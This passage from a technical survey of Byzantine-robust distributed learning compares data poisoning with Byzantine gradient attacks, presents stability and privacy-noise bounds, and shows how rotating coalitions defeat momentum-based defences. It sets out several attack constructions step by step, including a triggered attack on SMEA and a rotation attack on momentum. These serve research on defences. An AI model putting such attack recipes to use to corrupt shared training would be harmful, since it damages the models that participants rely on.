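A larger sample won't correct the bias in an unrepresentative coalition's estimates. Suppose the corrupted workers are hospitals that all treat elderly patients, and in some coordinate their gradients average one standard deviation above the general mean. Increasing the coalition from ten such hospitals to a hundred makes its estimate of the mean more precise, but the estimate is still centered one standard deviation too high. The coalition could correct its mean by looking at past shared models, which include the other hospitals' contributions, but those models reveal less about the spread of the gradients.

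In experiments, differences among workers' data usually hinder the defender more than the attacker. Fang and colleagues, and later Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, found that partly informed attacks generally did more damage as these differences grew, although the effect on Krum fluctuated in Fang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues found the same for MultiKrum, but under the trimmed mean the attack was weaker when the data were most uneven. They suggest that corrupted workers with lopsided data produce lopsided updates, which the trimmed mean is more likely to discard.

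Estimation failed most clearly in the tests of DnC on FEMNIST. A coalition that saw the honest gradients lowered accuracy by up to 79 points, which made the model useless, while one that didn't see them lowered it by at most 13. This is the best experimental evidence that hiding the gradients can protect a model, but the protection depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Against MultiKrum on the same data, a coalition that did not know the rule lowered accuracy by 79.5 points whether or not it saw the honest gradients. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr combined DnC with resampling, an early form of bucketing, the worst losses were 80.5 points with the gradients and 79.1 without them. A designer can't assume that hiding the gradients will help without testing the particular rule on data like the system's own.

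### Few corrupted workers, or an unknown rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also ran tests in which the server drew 10 of 50 workers per round, so a typical round included only two corrupted ones. When the coalition knew the rule, the strongest attack on one CIFAR10 network did 24 points of damage if the coalition saw the honest gradients and 17 if it didn't, averaged over the same five rules. That is a 29% reduction, compared with 7% when all 50 workers took part. On a second network, the reduction was 25% with 10 workers per round and 15% with all 50. This is what one would expect if smaller samples give worse estimates. It also bears on the realists' case, because selecting a few workers at random makes it harder for the coalition to estimate what it doesn't see, as well as keeping most of its members out of the round.

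Hiding the aggregation rule from a coalition protects training less than early results suggested. Fang and colleagues tried attacks designed for one rule on another. An attack built for the trimmed mean left Krum's error rate at 14%, the same as with no attack, and one built for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error rate only from 12% to 15%. But a coalition can attack without guessing the rule. Robust rules all limit the influence of vectors far from the rest, so the generic attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr keep the false vector within the spread of the gradients the coalition knows. When participants had similar data, these attacks did almost as much damage as attacks designed for the rule. On FEMNIST they did more on average, as the table shows. A coalition that knows the rule can also run the generic attack, so the designed attack was not the best one available on FEMNIST. Some of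 the damage that coalitions appeared to lose by not seeing the honest gradients was therefore due to a poor choice of attack.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

None of the three studies fully isolates how much a coalition gains from seeing the honest workers' messages. As with the realists' experiments, a clean test would repeat the same run, with the same random batches for the honest workers, and change only what the coalition sees. It would also give every coalition the same set of attacks and the same computing time, and let each choose its best attack, so that extra knowledge could never leave a coalition worse off.

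Comparing three versions of the coalition would then be more informative than comparing two. The first would see the actual honest messages. The second would see fresh gradients computed on the honest workers' data, but only as many as it could compute on its own, so it would sample the right population without seeing the actual draw. The third would have only its own data. The gap between the first and second would measure how much a small sample hinders the coalition, and the gap between the second and third would measure how much an unrepresentative sample does. Adding corrupted workers can close the first gap but not the second.

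The experimenter would need to measure the damage each attack does in one round, starting from the same model, as well as the damage at the end of training. Once the two attacks have produced different models, the honest workers compute different gradients, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of what the coalition knows.

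## Whether observing honest workers weakens the provable guarantee

Theorems can compare coalitions more cleanly than experiments can, because a proof can cover the best attack available to each coalition. The bounds described so far hold against a coalition that sees every honest message. The remaining question is whether a designer who could prevent this observation would get a better bound.

The theorems closest to this question compare Byzantine attacks with data poisoning, in which corrupted workers alter their data before training and then follow the algorithm. A poisoning coalition may know a great deal in advance, including the distribution of every honest worker's data, but it cannot react to events during training. It is also limited to sending gradients that some dataset could produce. Either restriction could therefore explain a gap between the two kinds of attack.

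### Two attacks with the same destination

The first result showed no gap. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied personalised federated learning, in which each user trains their own model and the loss penalises its distance from a shared global model. One hostile user wants to move the global model to a target of its choice. The server sums the gradients without a robust aggregation rule.

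The theorem assumes convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the personal model it wants, whatever the others supply. Under these conditions, the hostile user can drive the global model to a target with false gradients that settle down to a limit if, and only if, it can bring the model as close as it likes to that target by poisoning its data. The argument from gradients to data goes roughly as follows:

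1. If the false gradients converge, their limit is a gradient that some fixed false personal model would produce, at least approximately.
2. The hostile user can fabricate a large dataset that fits this false model, and the algorithm will learn nearly that model from it.
3. From then on the user follows the rules, and the global model ends up in nearly the same place.

Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a user who sends false gradients can adapt them to what it observes. Their theorem captures little of this advantage, because it compares only the endpoints of attacks that converge. It also proves only that a suitable poisoned dataset exists. That dataset depends on everyone else's data, so a poisoner who cannot see those data may not know how to build it, whereas an attacker who sends gradients can see how the global model changes and adjust its gradients.

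The lack of a robust aggregation rule is a bigger limitation. As Boudou and colleagues object, plain averaging has no guarantee once a worker misbehaves, so there is none to weaken. The 2022 experiments did include a simple protection, which replaced the squared distance in the penalty with a smooth version of the unsquared distance. This change caps the length of the gradient a user can plausibly send, and it stopped attackers from manipulating the model arbitrarily.

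### The same error under a robust rule

Two years later, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against Byzantine workers is overkill if real attackers can only poison data. This time the server uses a robust rule, and f of the n workers are corrupted, where f < n/2. Each honest worker draws fresh data from its own distribution in every round. The losses are smooth with constant L and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, so the gradient can be small only where the honest loss is close to its minimum. As before, G² bounds how much the honest workers' gradients differ.

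When f workers are poisoned, no standard gradient-based algorithm can guarantee an error (the gap between the final loss and its minimum) below the order of (f/n)·G²/μ. An error of the same order is achievable with f Byzantine workers if each worker sends a running average of its gradients and the server takes the trimmed mean. So in this setting, though Byzantine attacks are stronger, they do no more harm than poisoning, apart from constant factors.

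The proof of the lower bound uses the same two cases as the earlier proof for κ, except that the sixteen 0s and four 1s are now the workers' data. The server receives the same gradients whether the poisoned workers hold 1s or 0s. The coalition only needs to hold the right data from the start, so it doesn't have to see any messages.

Speed is nearly the same as well. To come within η of the unavoidable error, training with poisoned workers takes at least the order of

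((1 + f)/n)·σ²/(μη) + (L/μ)·log(Q₀/η)

rounds, where σ² is the variance of the noise in one honest gradient and Q₀ is the initial error. With 20 workers and four corrupted, the first term is as large as it would be with only four workers, all honest. The reason is that some data points may be rare but important. If only four honest workers ever draw such a point, the server can't tell whether they found it or four poisoned workers invented it. The bound for Byzantine workers has the same form, except that the first term is larger by a factor of L/μ. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that a better lower bound would remove this difference.

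Bounds of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. For 20 workers with four corrupted, the two-case argument gives a lower bound of G²/(24μ), while the Byzantine theorem gives an upper bound of 12G²/μ, nearly 300 times as large. These theorems therefore don't rule out a sizeable benefit from hiding honest messages.

The 2024 paper also considers a coalition that corrupts a few data points on every worker instead of all the data on a few workers. If b of each worker's m points are corrupt, the extra error is on the order of (b/m)·σ²/μ, where σ² now measures the spread of the data within a worker. This error doesn't depend on G, so when workers differ greatly, corrupting all the data on 10% of them does more harm than corrupting 10% of the data on every worker.

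### How much one data point can matter

Assuming fresh data in every round is convenient for theorists, but most real workers reuse a fixed dataset. The model may then have a lower loss on those data than on new data, and the difference is called the generalisation error. In several earlier experiments, models did worse on unseen data under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning, but possibly only because the poisoning attacks were badly designed. Boudou and colleagues proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that bad attack design does not explain the whole gap.

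They used a property called uniform stability. Take two honest datasets, S and S′, that are identical except for one data point held by one honest worker, and train a model on each. An algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every test point z,

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the loss and the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. The expected generalisation error is then at most ε. This is because a training point and a new point come from the same distribution, and differ only in that the model has seen one of them. If swapping one for the other hardly changes the loss, the model must do about equally well on both.

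The main theorems assume a smooth convex loss whose gradients have norm at most C. Training runs for T rounds at learning rate γ, and each honest worker has m data points. The server uses SMEA, which averages the n − f vectors with the least spread. With no corrupted workers, ε is at most 2γC²T/(nm). Corrupted workers add the following overhead, in units of γC²T and ignoring constants.

| Corrupted workers | Data poisoning | Byzantine failures |
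|---|---|---|
| Fewer than n/3 | f/(n − f) | At most √(f/(n − f)) |
| From n/3 to clearly below n/2 | f/(n − f) | √(f/(n − f)) |
| Close to n/2 | f/(n − f) | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) |

The proof for data poisoning compares the two training runs round by round. Changing a data point may change which workers SMEA selects, but any two selections of n − f workers have at least n − 2f in common. For these shared workers, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves the two models further apart if γ is small enough. At most f workers in each selection are missing from the other. Poisoned workers still send real gradients, so every gradient has length at most C, and the models separate by at most 2γC·f/(n − f) per round, plus a small amount for the changed data point. After T rounds, the distance between the models is at most T times this bound, and their losses differ by at most C times the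 distance.

This argument fails for Byzantine workers because the vectors they send need not be gradients of any loss function. The proof for Byzantine workers instead compares each run with what the honest average would have produced. In both runs the output is within √κ·C of that average, so the two models can separate by about 2γ√κ·C per round. For SMEA, κ is of order f/n when f is well below n/2, so this separation scales with √(f/n), which is much larger than f/n when f/n is small.

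For strongly convex losses, the overhead does not accumulate across rounds, because each step also brings the two models closer together. The two upper bounds still differ, with order f/(n − 2f) for poisoning and √κ for Byzantine workers.

### An attack triggered by one message

An upper bound might be larger only because the proof is weaker. To show that the Byzantine overhead is real when f is at least n/3, Boudou and colleagues constructed an attack that produces it. The model has a single parameter θ, and the loss on a data point z, which lies between −C and C, is zθ. The gradient is then simply z, wherever the model is. The attack works like this:

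1. Half the honest workers hold only the value C and the other half only −C. (This assumes that their number is even.) Their average is 0 and their variance is C², the largest possible.
2. Every Byzantine worker sends β = C·(1 + (n − f)/(2√(f(n − 2f)))). The f Byzantine values and n − 2f of the honest Cs form a group with a variance of only C²/4, so SMEA selects this group and discards every worker at −C. Its output is C·(1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f))), which is larger than any real gradient.
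3. The coalition watches worker 1, which holds C. If one of this worker's m data points changes from C to 0, its message falls to C·(1 − 1/m). The coalition then sends an enormous value instead of β. SMEA discards it and averages the honest workers, so the output is almost 0.

The second step works only if f is at least n/3, because the selected group includes n − 2f honest workers, all of whom must come from the (n − f)/2 that hold C. With fewer Byzantine workers, any group containing the whole coalition must also include some honest workers that hold −C. This increases the group's variance, so the Byzantine workers have to send less extreme values to be selected.

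Suppose 15 workers train a model for 1,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, with C = 1 and m = 100. With f = 5, five honest workers send 1 and five send −1. The five Byzantine workers each send 2, SMEA averages the five 2s with the five 1s to get 1.5, and the model ends at −15. If one of the 1,000 honest data points changes, the model ends at 0.01 instead. With f = 7, only eight workers are honest, and SMEA averages seven Byzantine values with a single 1.

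| | f = 5 | f = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Value each Byzantine worker sends | 2 | 2.51 |
| Output of SMEA | 1.5 | 2.32 |
| Final model | −15 | −23.2 |
| Final model after one data point changes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Most the model could change under data poisoning | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Separation factor | 2 | 3.0 |

The separation factor in the last row is (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). Boudou and colleagues proved that, for some data, a Byzantine attack produces a larger generalisation error than any data poisoning does, by at least the order of this factor. The factor is 2 when f = n/3 and exceeds √n/2 as f approaches n/2. It ignores constants, and in the example the attack changes the model by 1.5 times the poisoning limit when f = 5 but by only 1.3 times when f = 7.

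The attack in their simulation was stronger. The simulation also had 15 workers, with one data point per honest worker, and f ranged from 1 to 7. The coalition used one honest worker's first message to decide which direction to push the model, then always sent the most extreme value that SMEA would still select. The generalisation error was much higher than under the worst data poisoning for every f, including those below n/3.

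When fewer than n/3 workers are Byzantine, it is an open question whether the gap is more than a constant factor. The best known lower bound for Byzantine workers in this range is of order f/(n − 2f), the same order as the overhead from poisoning, and Boudou and colleagues conjecture that it can't be improved. With three Byzantine workers out of 15, the attack behind that bound changes the model in the example by about 6.7, while poisoning can change it by at most 5.0. Designers of most systems expect fewer than a third of workers to be corrupt, so the theorem proves a difference in order only for levels of corruption above those they expect.

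The example is also extreme because the honest workers disagree as much as possible and the loss is linear. A linear loss has no minimum, so the model keeps drifting for as long as training continues.

The result is consistent with the 2024 theorem. The optimisation analysis depends on how far the server's output is from the honest average in each round, and in the worst case poisoned workers can distort that output about as badly as Byzantine ones. Stability instead depends on how differently the corrupted workers behave in two almost identical runs. Byzantine workers can change their behaviour entirely between the runs, while poisoned workers hold the same data in both.

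### How much of the gap is due to observation

The Byzantine coalition in this proof reads honest messages and also sends values that no dataset could produce, so the theorem doesn't isolate the effect of reading those messages.

In the example, the coalition does not need to observe the honest workers. Suppose the five Byzantine workers send 2.998 in every round. Before worker 1's data point changes, the group that contains them has a variance of 0.998, just below the honest workers' variance of 1, so SMEA selects it. The output is about 2, and the model ends near −20. When the data point changes, worker 1's message falls from 1 to 0.99, which raises the variance of the coalition's group to just over 1 and lowers that of the honest workers to 0.998. SMEA now selects the honest workers, and the model stays near 0. The coalition sends the same messages in both cases, but the change in selection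 moves the model by more than the published attack does.

This works only if the value 2.998 matches the honest data to within a few thousandths. Stability is defined over the worst pair of datasets, so the match is automatic in the analysis, but a real coalition would have to be very well informed or very lucky to achieve it. A coalition that can see the messages doesn't need this precision, and it can push the model the other way in the second run, which roughly doubles the change.

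Clipping every vector to length at most C before applying SMEA makes the effect of observation alone clearer. Honest gradients are never longer than C, so they stay the same, and the proof for data poisoning needs only one change. A Byzantine worker that SMEA selects in both runs can now send different vectors in each, up to 2C apart. There are at most f such workers, so even if the coalition sees everything, the overhead is at most 2f/(n − f), twice the f/(n − f) bound for data poisoning. The server must know C, which is a real restriction, but many systems already clip gradients for privacy.

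Boudou and colleagues recommend limiting the length of the server's output for a similar reason, but leave the analysis to future work. They also suggest cryptographic proofs that each update comes from data a worker has committed to, which would limit Byzantine workers to data poisoning.

### Noise that hides a data point

Privacy noise allows a more direct test because it changes what the coalition can learn but not what it can send. Boudou and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, again study SMEA, but each honest worker now adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its gradient. The coalition sees all the noisy messages. The triggered attack relied on an exact difference of C/m between two messages, and noise can conceal a difference that small.

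The coalition can still attack in two phases. In the simplest version, the model has one parameter and every honest data point is 0, except that worker 1 may hold one point equal to C. The coalition knows all the other data. For the first k rounds, it sends harmless vectors and records worker 1's messages. Their average is close to C/m if worker 1 holds the point and close to 0 if not, with noise of σ/√k. The coalition compares this average with a threshold to guess whether the point is present, which is a membership inference attack. For the rest of training, it pushes the model up or down according to its guess, using values that SMEA will probably select.

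The noise in the two phases is independent, so the proof can multiply two quantities:

instability ≥ (probability that the inference succeeds) × (damage when it succeeds).

More noise spreads out the honest messages, so SMEA has to accept vectors further from the centre, and the damage the coalition can do grows in proportion to σ. In a model with d parameters, it grows like σ·√(1 + d/(n − f)), so it is worse for large models. But more noise also makes the inference less reliable.

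Suppose again that C = 1 and m = 100, and that the coalition listens for 500 rounds and sets its threshold halfway between the two possible averages. The inference succeeds if, given the same noise, it would be right for either dataset. In the table, one unit is the damage at σ = 0.05, and we assume that the loss can change by at most eight units.

| σ | Inference succeeds | Damage if it succeeds | Product |
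|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 2 | 1.47 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 4 | 1.70 |
| 0.4 | 22% | 8 | 1.76 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 8 | 0.89 |
| 1.6 | 6% | 8 | 0.45 |

With little noise, the inference almost always succeeds, so adding noise mainly helps the coalition. As the noise increases further, the chance of success falls almost as fast as the damage grows, so their product levels off. This product starts to fall only when the damage reaches its limit, which requires a bounded loss. Designers can bound the loss by keeping the parameters within a fixed region.

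Differential privacy also bounds the generalisation error under every possible attack. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one data point raises the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. If the loss lies between 0 and ℓ∞, the algorithm is then uniformly stable to within ℓ∞·(e^ε − 1 + δ). This bound approaches zero as the noise grows, so the generalisation error must eventually fall.

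Reaching that point takes a lot of noise. The bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.69, because above that it exceeds the largest possible loss. Over 1,000 rounds, with 100 data points per worker and δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 0.69 requires σ to be about 4.4 times the length of the longest possible gradient. In the table, the product starts to fall after σ = 0.4, where ε is about 7.6, but that result is for one particular attack. Boudou and colleagues think practical privacy settings usually lie in the range where more noise makes generalisation worse.

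### Seven workers with noise

They tested the prediction with seven workers, usually one of them Byzantine, and 200 data points per honest worker. They used few workers because SMEA needs much more computation as the number of workers grows. The tasks were classifying synthetic data and handwritten digits with logistic regression, and CIFAR10 images with a small neural network. For each task they tried nine noise levels, the highest 256 times the lowest.

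On the synthetic data and the digits, the generalisation error rose and then fell as the noise increased. The pattern on CIFAR10 was broadly similar but harder to interpret, and the theory doesn't cover neural networks. In the synthetic task, the error increased sharply when three of the seven workers, more than a third, were Byzantine. Models with more parameters also generalised worse at low noise levels, although the error did not follow the predicted square root.

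These results support the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. In each round, the simulated coalition searched for the most damaging vector that SMEA would accept. It did not run the two-phase attack or try to infer whether a particular data point was present. The later fall in the error might therefore have another cause, such as the general tendency of noise to reduce overfitting.

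A lower generalisation error does not necessarily mean a better model. Generalisation error is the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data, so it is low for a model that has learned mostly noise and does equally badly on both. Earlier work by Allouah and colleagues showed that privacy noise and Byzantine workers together make it harder to fit the training data.

### What the coalition gains from the honest seeds

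If the coalition knows the random seed that generates worker 1's noise, it can reproduce the noise, subtract it from the first message and see whether the gradient is 0 or C/m. The inference then succeeds every time, however much noise the worker adds. (This seed belongs to a single worker, unlike the seeds that pairs of honest workers share in the system described earlier.)

In the table, the product becomes equal to the damage, so at σ = 0.8 it rises from 0.89 to 8. The noise no longer hides the data point, but it still spreads out the honest messages, which lets the coalition do more damage. In this example, the honest workers would be better off adding no noise.

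The privacy bound holds even against a coalition that knows every data point but one and reads every message, as long as it doesn't have the seed. Having the seed changes only what the coalition knows, since it controls the same workers, sees the same messages and faces the same aggregation rule either way. Many definitions of an omniscient adversary mention the algorithm, the data and the honest messages but not the honest workers' random choices, so they leave unclear whether the bound holds.

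## Who knows which workers are honest, and whether the corrupted set may change

A Byzantine coalition knows which workers are honest without intercepting any messages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that Byzantine nodes know one another, and so know that all the others are honest. An honest node knows only its own status, and the server doesn't know which nodes are honest either.

The coalition knows which workers are honest because a single adversary controls all its members. Attackers working separately could identify one another no better than the server can.

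### What the coalition gains by recognising its members

Attackers who know about each other can attack plain averaging more precisely. Suppose four honest workers send values that average 1, and two attackers each want the average of all six to be −1. If they coordinate, they send two numbers that add up to −10. An attacker that believes it is alone expects the other five values to add up to 5, so it sends −11. If both do this, the average is −3 instead of −1, but training is ruined either way.

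Coordination allows attackers a larger shift against Krum. In the earlier example with ten corrupted workers out of 50, a coalition that knew the true mean could shift ten identical vectors by up to 1.27 standard deviations and still have Krum select one. If each attacker picks its own random direction, their vectors are too far apart to improve one another's Krum scores, and the limit falls to 1.00, the same as for a lone attacker. Separate attackers also can't pool their gradients, so each estimates the mean less accurately.

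Coordination sometimes adds nothing to an attack. Attackers who each vote against the true sign in signSGD do as much harm as a coalition, and attackers who follow the same published recipe may push in the same direction without any contact. A bound that holds for every list of vectors, such as (f, κ)-robustness, applies whether or not attackers coordinate, so assuming a coalition does not loosen it.

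### Fixed, growing and changing coalitions

Most theorems fix the coalition's membership at the start of training, but an adversary might instead take over workers during training and keep them. A theorem for a fixed set usually covers this case too, as long as the total number of corrupted workers never exceeds f. A Byzantine worker may behave honestly for any number of rounds, so a worker taken over later can be counted as Byzantine from the first round.

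The exception is an adversary that looks at the honest gradients before deciding whom to corrupt. If it takes over the ten workers out of 100 whose gradients are highest in some coordinate, the other 90 workers' gradients will average about 0.2 standard deviations below the true mean in that coordinate, before the coalition has sent anything. A proof that assumes the remaining gradients are unbiased then no longer applies.

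Chen and colleagues let the adversary choose a new set of up to f workers to corrupt in every round. Su and Xu (2019), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, call this the mobile Byzantine fault model and add that a worker returns to normal as soon as the adversary releases it.

Both papers obtain guarantees against this adversary for strongly convex problems. In each round, every worker computes its gradient on all its data, and the server combines the results without using any record of earlier rounds. With N data points, d parameters and f corrupted workers, Chen and colleagues' method reaches a parameter error of order √(df/N), which Su and Xu reduced to √(f/N) + √(d/N). For a million data points, 1,000 parameters and ten corrupted workers, these errors are 0.1 and 0.035, ignoring constants, compared with a best possible error of 0.032 without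 faults. Extra rounds soon stop helping, after which only more data reduces the error.

### Why a server needs to know who sent what

Large-scale training usually relies on small random batches, so the honest gradients contain fresh noise in every round and the coalition can hide in it. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that an algorithm can't overcome this if it ignores which worker sent which vector. For some strongly convex problems, the final loss then stays above its minimum by at least the order of

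(f/n)·σ²/μ,

however long training continues. Here σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures how steeply the loss curves. The theorem covers Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. It needs enough corrupted workers, about 32 for a run of 1,000 rounds.

Suppose 100 workers train a model with one parameter, and in every round about ten of them send 5 and the rest send 0. All the workers may be honest, with an honest gradient equal to 5 one time in ten, in which case the true gradient is 0.5. Or the true gradient may be 0, with a coalition sending the fives. An algorithm that uses only these values must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A server that records which worker sent each value can distinguish the cases after a few rounds, because a fixed coalition sends the fives from the same few workers, whereas the workers sending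 honest fives change from round to round.

If the coalition can move to a different random set of workers in each round, the server can learn nothing from the workers' identities. *Learning from History* states explicitly that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm and that convergence to the optimum is impossible.

This is consistent with Su and Xu's result. Each of their workers averages gradients over all N/n of its data points, which divides the variance by N/n. Putting this smaller variance into the lower bound gives an excess loss of order f/N, which corresponds to a parameter error of √(f/N), the same term as in their result.

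Designers therefore face a trade-off, which *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* also notes. Rules without memory need only a limit on the number of corrupted workers in each round, so a changing coalition doesn't affect them, but they leave an error that more rounds don't remove. For example, the bound in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* for FedRo, the robust version of FedAvg described earlier, contains such an error even when all workers have similar data. Removing it requires memory, which helps only if the same workers stay corrupted for long enough.

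### Keeping a record of each worker

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed a server that adds up all the gradients each worker has ever sent. The noise in an honest worker's gradients partly cancels, so after T rounds it shifts the worker's total by an amount of order √T, while a constant bias shifts it in proportion to T. The server compares each total with that of a typical worker, whose total is close to those of more than half the workers, and permanently removes any worker whose total is too far away. It also tests a second total, which measures how each worker's gradients line up with the model's movement since the start. A Byzantine worker can pass both tests, but the proof shows that it then has little influence. For convex losses, the excess loss due to the coalition shrinks like (f/n)/√T, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic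 factors.

Detection time depends on how steady the corruption is. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of σ in one coordinate, and a fixed Byzantine worker adds a bias of 0.1σ to that coordinate every round. After T rounds, the accumulated bias is 0.1σT, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about σ√T. The bias exceeds three standard deviations of the noise when 0.1T > 3√T, or after about 900 rounds.

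Now suppose the coalition rotates, so that it controls each worker only a fifth of the time. Its size and the damage it does in each round stay the same, but each worker's average bias is now 0.02σ. The bias takes 22,500 rounds to exceed the same limit, 25 times as long as before.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it requires the server to know what an unbiased total looks like. Alistarh and colleagues' server can only compare workers with one another. If all the workers take equal turns being corrupted, their totals drift together and none stands out. Random turns would create differences of only about 0.04σ√T, too small to detect against the honest noise of σ√T, however long the server waits.

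Pausing an attack is less effective than rotating it among workers. *FedIDM* (2026) assumes that malicious workers attack in a randomly chosen half of the rounds. In the example, a fixed malicious worker that did this would stand out after 3,600 rounds instead of 900, but it would do only half the damage per round on average, because no other worker takes over while it pauses.

Starting late also delays detection somewhat. A worker that behaves honestly for 900 rounds and then adds the same bias stands out about 1,460 rounds after the switch, because its total still includes the noise from its honest period. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which extends the method to neural networks, limits this effect by restarting the totals at regular intervals. In its tests against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the method reached about 92% accuracy on CIFAR10, while none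 of the memoryless defences exceeded 34%.

The server can also readmit every worker at each restart. This lets a repaired machine rejoin, and it allows honest and corrupted workers to swap places, provided they do so at a restart. *Learning from History* objects that permanently removing a worker is risky, and that the version with restarts is sensitive to how often they happen.

### Momentum, and how to defeat it by rotation

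The method in *Learning from History* removes nobody. Each worker sends its momentum instead of its latest gradient:

mᵢ ← (1 − α)·mᵢ + α·gᵢ.

Momentum averages over roughly the last 1/α rounds. With α = 0.01, it reduces the standard deviation of the honest noise at least tenfold but leaves a steady bias as large as before. A robust rule can then detect the bias, or at least limit it to the much smaller spread of the honest momentums. If α shrinks like 1/√T, where T is now the planned length of the run, the squared gradient falls towards zero at a rate of order √((1/n + f/n)/T).

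The proof assumes a fixed set of corrupted workers, and Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, constructed an attack that shows why. There are three workers, and the adversary controls one at a time:

1. It adds a bias v to the first worker's momentum and maintains it for 1/(3α) rounds, or about 33 rounds when α = 0.01.
2. It moves to the second worker and then the third, for the same length of time each. The released workers compute honest gradients again, but their momentum still contains the bias, which fades by a factor of 1 − α per round.
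3. It returns to the first worker after 2/(3α) rounds, when at least 48% of the bias remains, and restores it to full strength.

From the second cycle on, all three momentums carry between 48% and 100% of the same bias in every round. No aggregation rule can remove an error that all its inputs share, and v can be as large as the adversary likes. The attack needs only about 3√T switches, or 300 in a run of 10,000 rounds. In a simulation with a two-parameter model, the final error grew with the strength of the attack when the corrupted worker rotated, but not when the same worker stayed corrupted throughout.

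The attack works because a worker keeps its momentum after the adversary releases it. Su and Xu could assume that a released worker recovers at once because their workers carry nothing over from one round to the next.

### Shortening the memory

Dorfman and colleagues keep the benefit of averaging but confine it to a single round. At the start of each round, the server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current model. The server applies a robust rule three times: to single gradients, to averages of 2ᴶ⁻¹ gradients and to averages of 2ᴶ gradients. Calling the results a₀, a₁ and a₂, it updates the model with

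a₀ + 2ᴶ·(a₂ − a₁).

Large values of J are rare, but the factor 2ᴶ exactly makes up for this, so the expected update is the same as if every worker had averaged the largest permitted number of gradients in every round. In a run of 1,000 rounds, that number is 512, and the server omits the correction if J would require more. The workers compute at most about 15 gradients per round on average, and about two of the 1,000 rounds require 512.

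Nothing carries over to the next round, so the coalition may change between any two rounds without affecting the guarantee. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns coalitions that can change after every gradient. Here the same workers have to stay corrupted while they compute a whole batch.

A switch in the middle of a round is more dangerous. The longest rounds are the most likely to contain one, and they are also the rounds in which the server multiplies the correction by up to 512. Dorfman and colleagues therefore add a filter that discards the correction if a₂ and a₁ differ by more than honest noise could explain. If s of the T rounds contain a switch, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

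V·√(γ/T) + V²·γ·s/T,

ignoring logarithms and properties of the loss. V is the furthest that an honest gradient can stray from the true one, and γ is 2κ + 1/n. As long as s is no more than about √T, which is 100 in a run of 10,000 rounds, the first term dominates and the rate is the same as for a fixed coalition. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to s. If switches happen within a constant share of all rounds, the bound no longer falls to zero.

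The experiments suggest that momentum with a shorter memory works better when the Byzantine group changes. Dorfman and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and drew a new Byzantine group at regular intervals. Momentum with α = 0.01, whose memory spans about 100 rounds, failed when the group changed every 100 rounds. With α = 0.1, it still worked when the group changed every 20 rounds. Their own method was stable even when the group changed every five rounds. All the methods used the same total number of gradients.

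On CIFAR10, each of 25 workers became Byzantine at random for 10 or 50 rounds at a time. Momentum did slightly better than the new method when about a tenth of the workers were corrupted on average, and much worse when about a third were. These experiments didn't use the filter, so they don't show how well it works.

The theory of Dorfman and colleagues assumes that all workers draw from the same data, and they say that applying the method directly to workers with different data gives poorer bounds. It also assumes that the noise never exceeds a maximum V, which rules out Gaussian noise, although they expect the analysis to extend to that case. One version of the method doesn't need the number of Byzantine workers as an input, but it tolerates fewer switches.

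### Which guarantees survive, and where switching is plausible

The table compares the methods for workers with similar data. The lengths of memory are for a run of 10,000 rounds and ignore constants.

| Method | Memory | Lasting error | Changes in the coalition that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, trimmed mean and other memoryless rules | None | Yes | Any, with at most f corrupted workers per round |
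| Chen and colleagues; Su and Xu | None | Yes, but smaller with more data | Any, with at most f corrupted workers per round |
| Alistarh and colleagues | 10,000 rounds | None | None, unless at most f workers are ever corrupted |
| The same idea with restarts | About 320 rounds | None | Swaps at restarts |
| Momentum | About 100 rounds | None | None, unless at most f workers are ever corrupted |
| Dorfman and colleagues | About 13 gradients, within one round | None | Any between rounds; within about 100 rounds at full speed |

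Irregular participation looks similar to a changing coalition but is easier to handle. The server may select workers at random, or orbits and weather may determine which workers can take part, as in the satellite networks that Maric and Abbas consider. In both cases, the same workers remain corrupted throughout, so the server can still keep a record of each worker, as in the method of Otsuka and colleagues.

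Dorfman and colleagues give several reasons why workers might switch between honest and corrupted behavior in practice. A software update can open or close a security hole, volunteers' computers can fail and recover, and a worker whose data is partly poisoned sends a clean or corrupted gradient depending on which examples it draws.

Most of these causes don't produce the attack that the theorems assume. Machines that fail at different times aren't coordinating, so their errors are unlikely to push the model steadily in one direction. A deliberate attacker could coordinate its workers but usually has little reason to change which ones it controls. To rotate through a group of hospitals, it would have to break into nearly all of them and give up each one in turn, even though keeping them would give it a majority that no aggregation rule could withstand.

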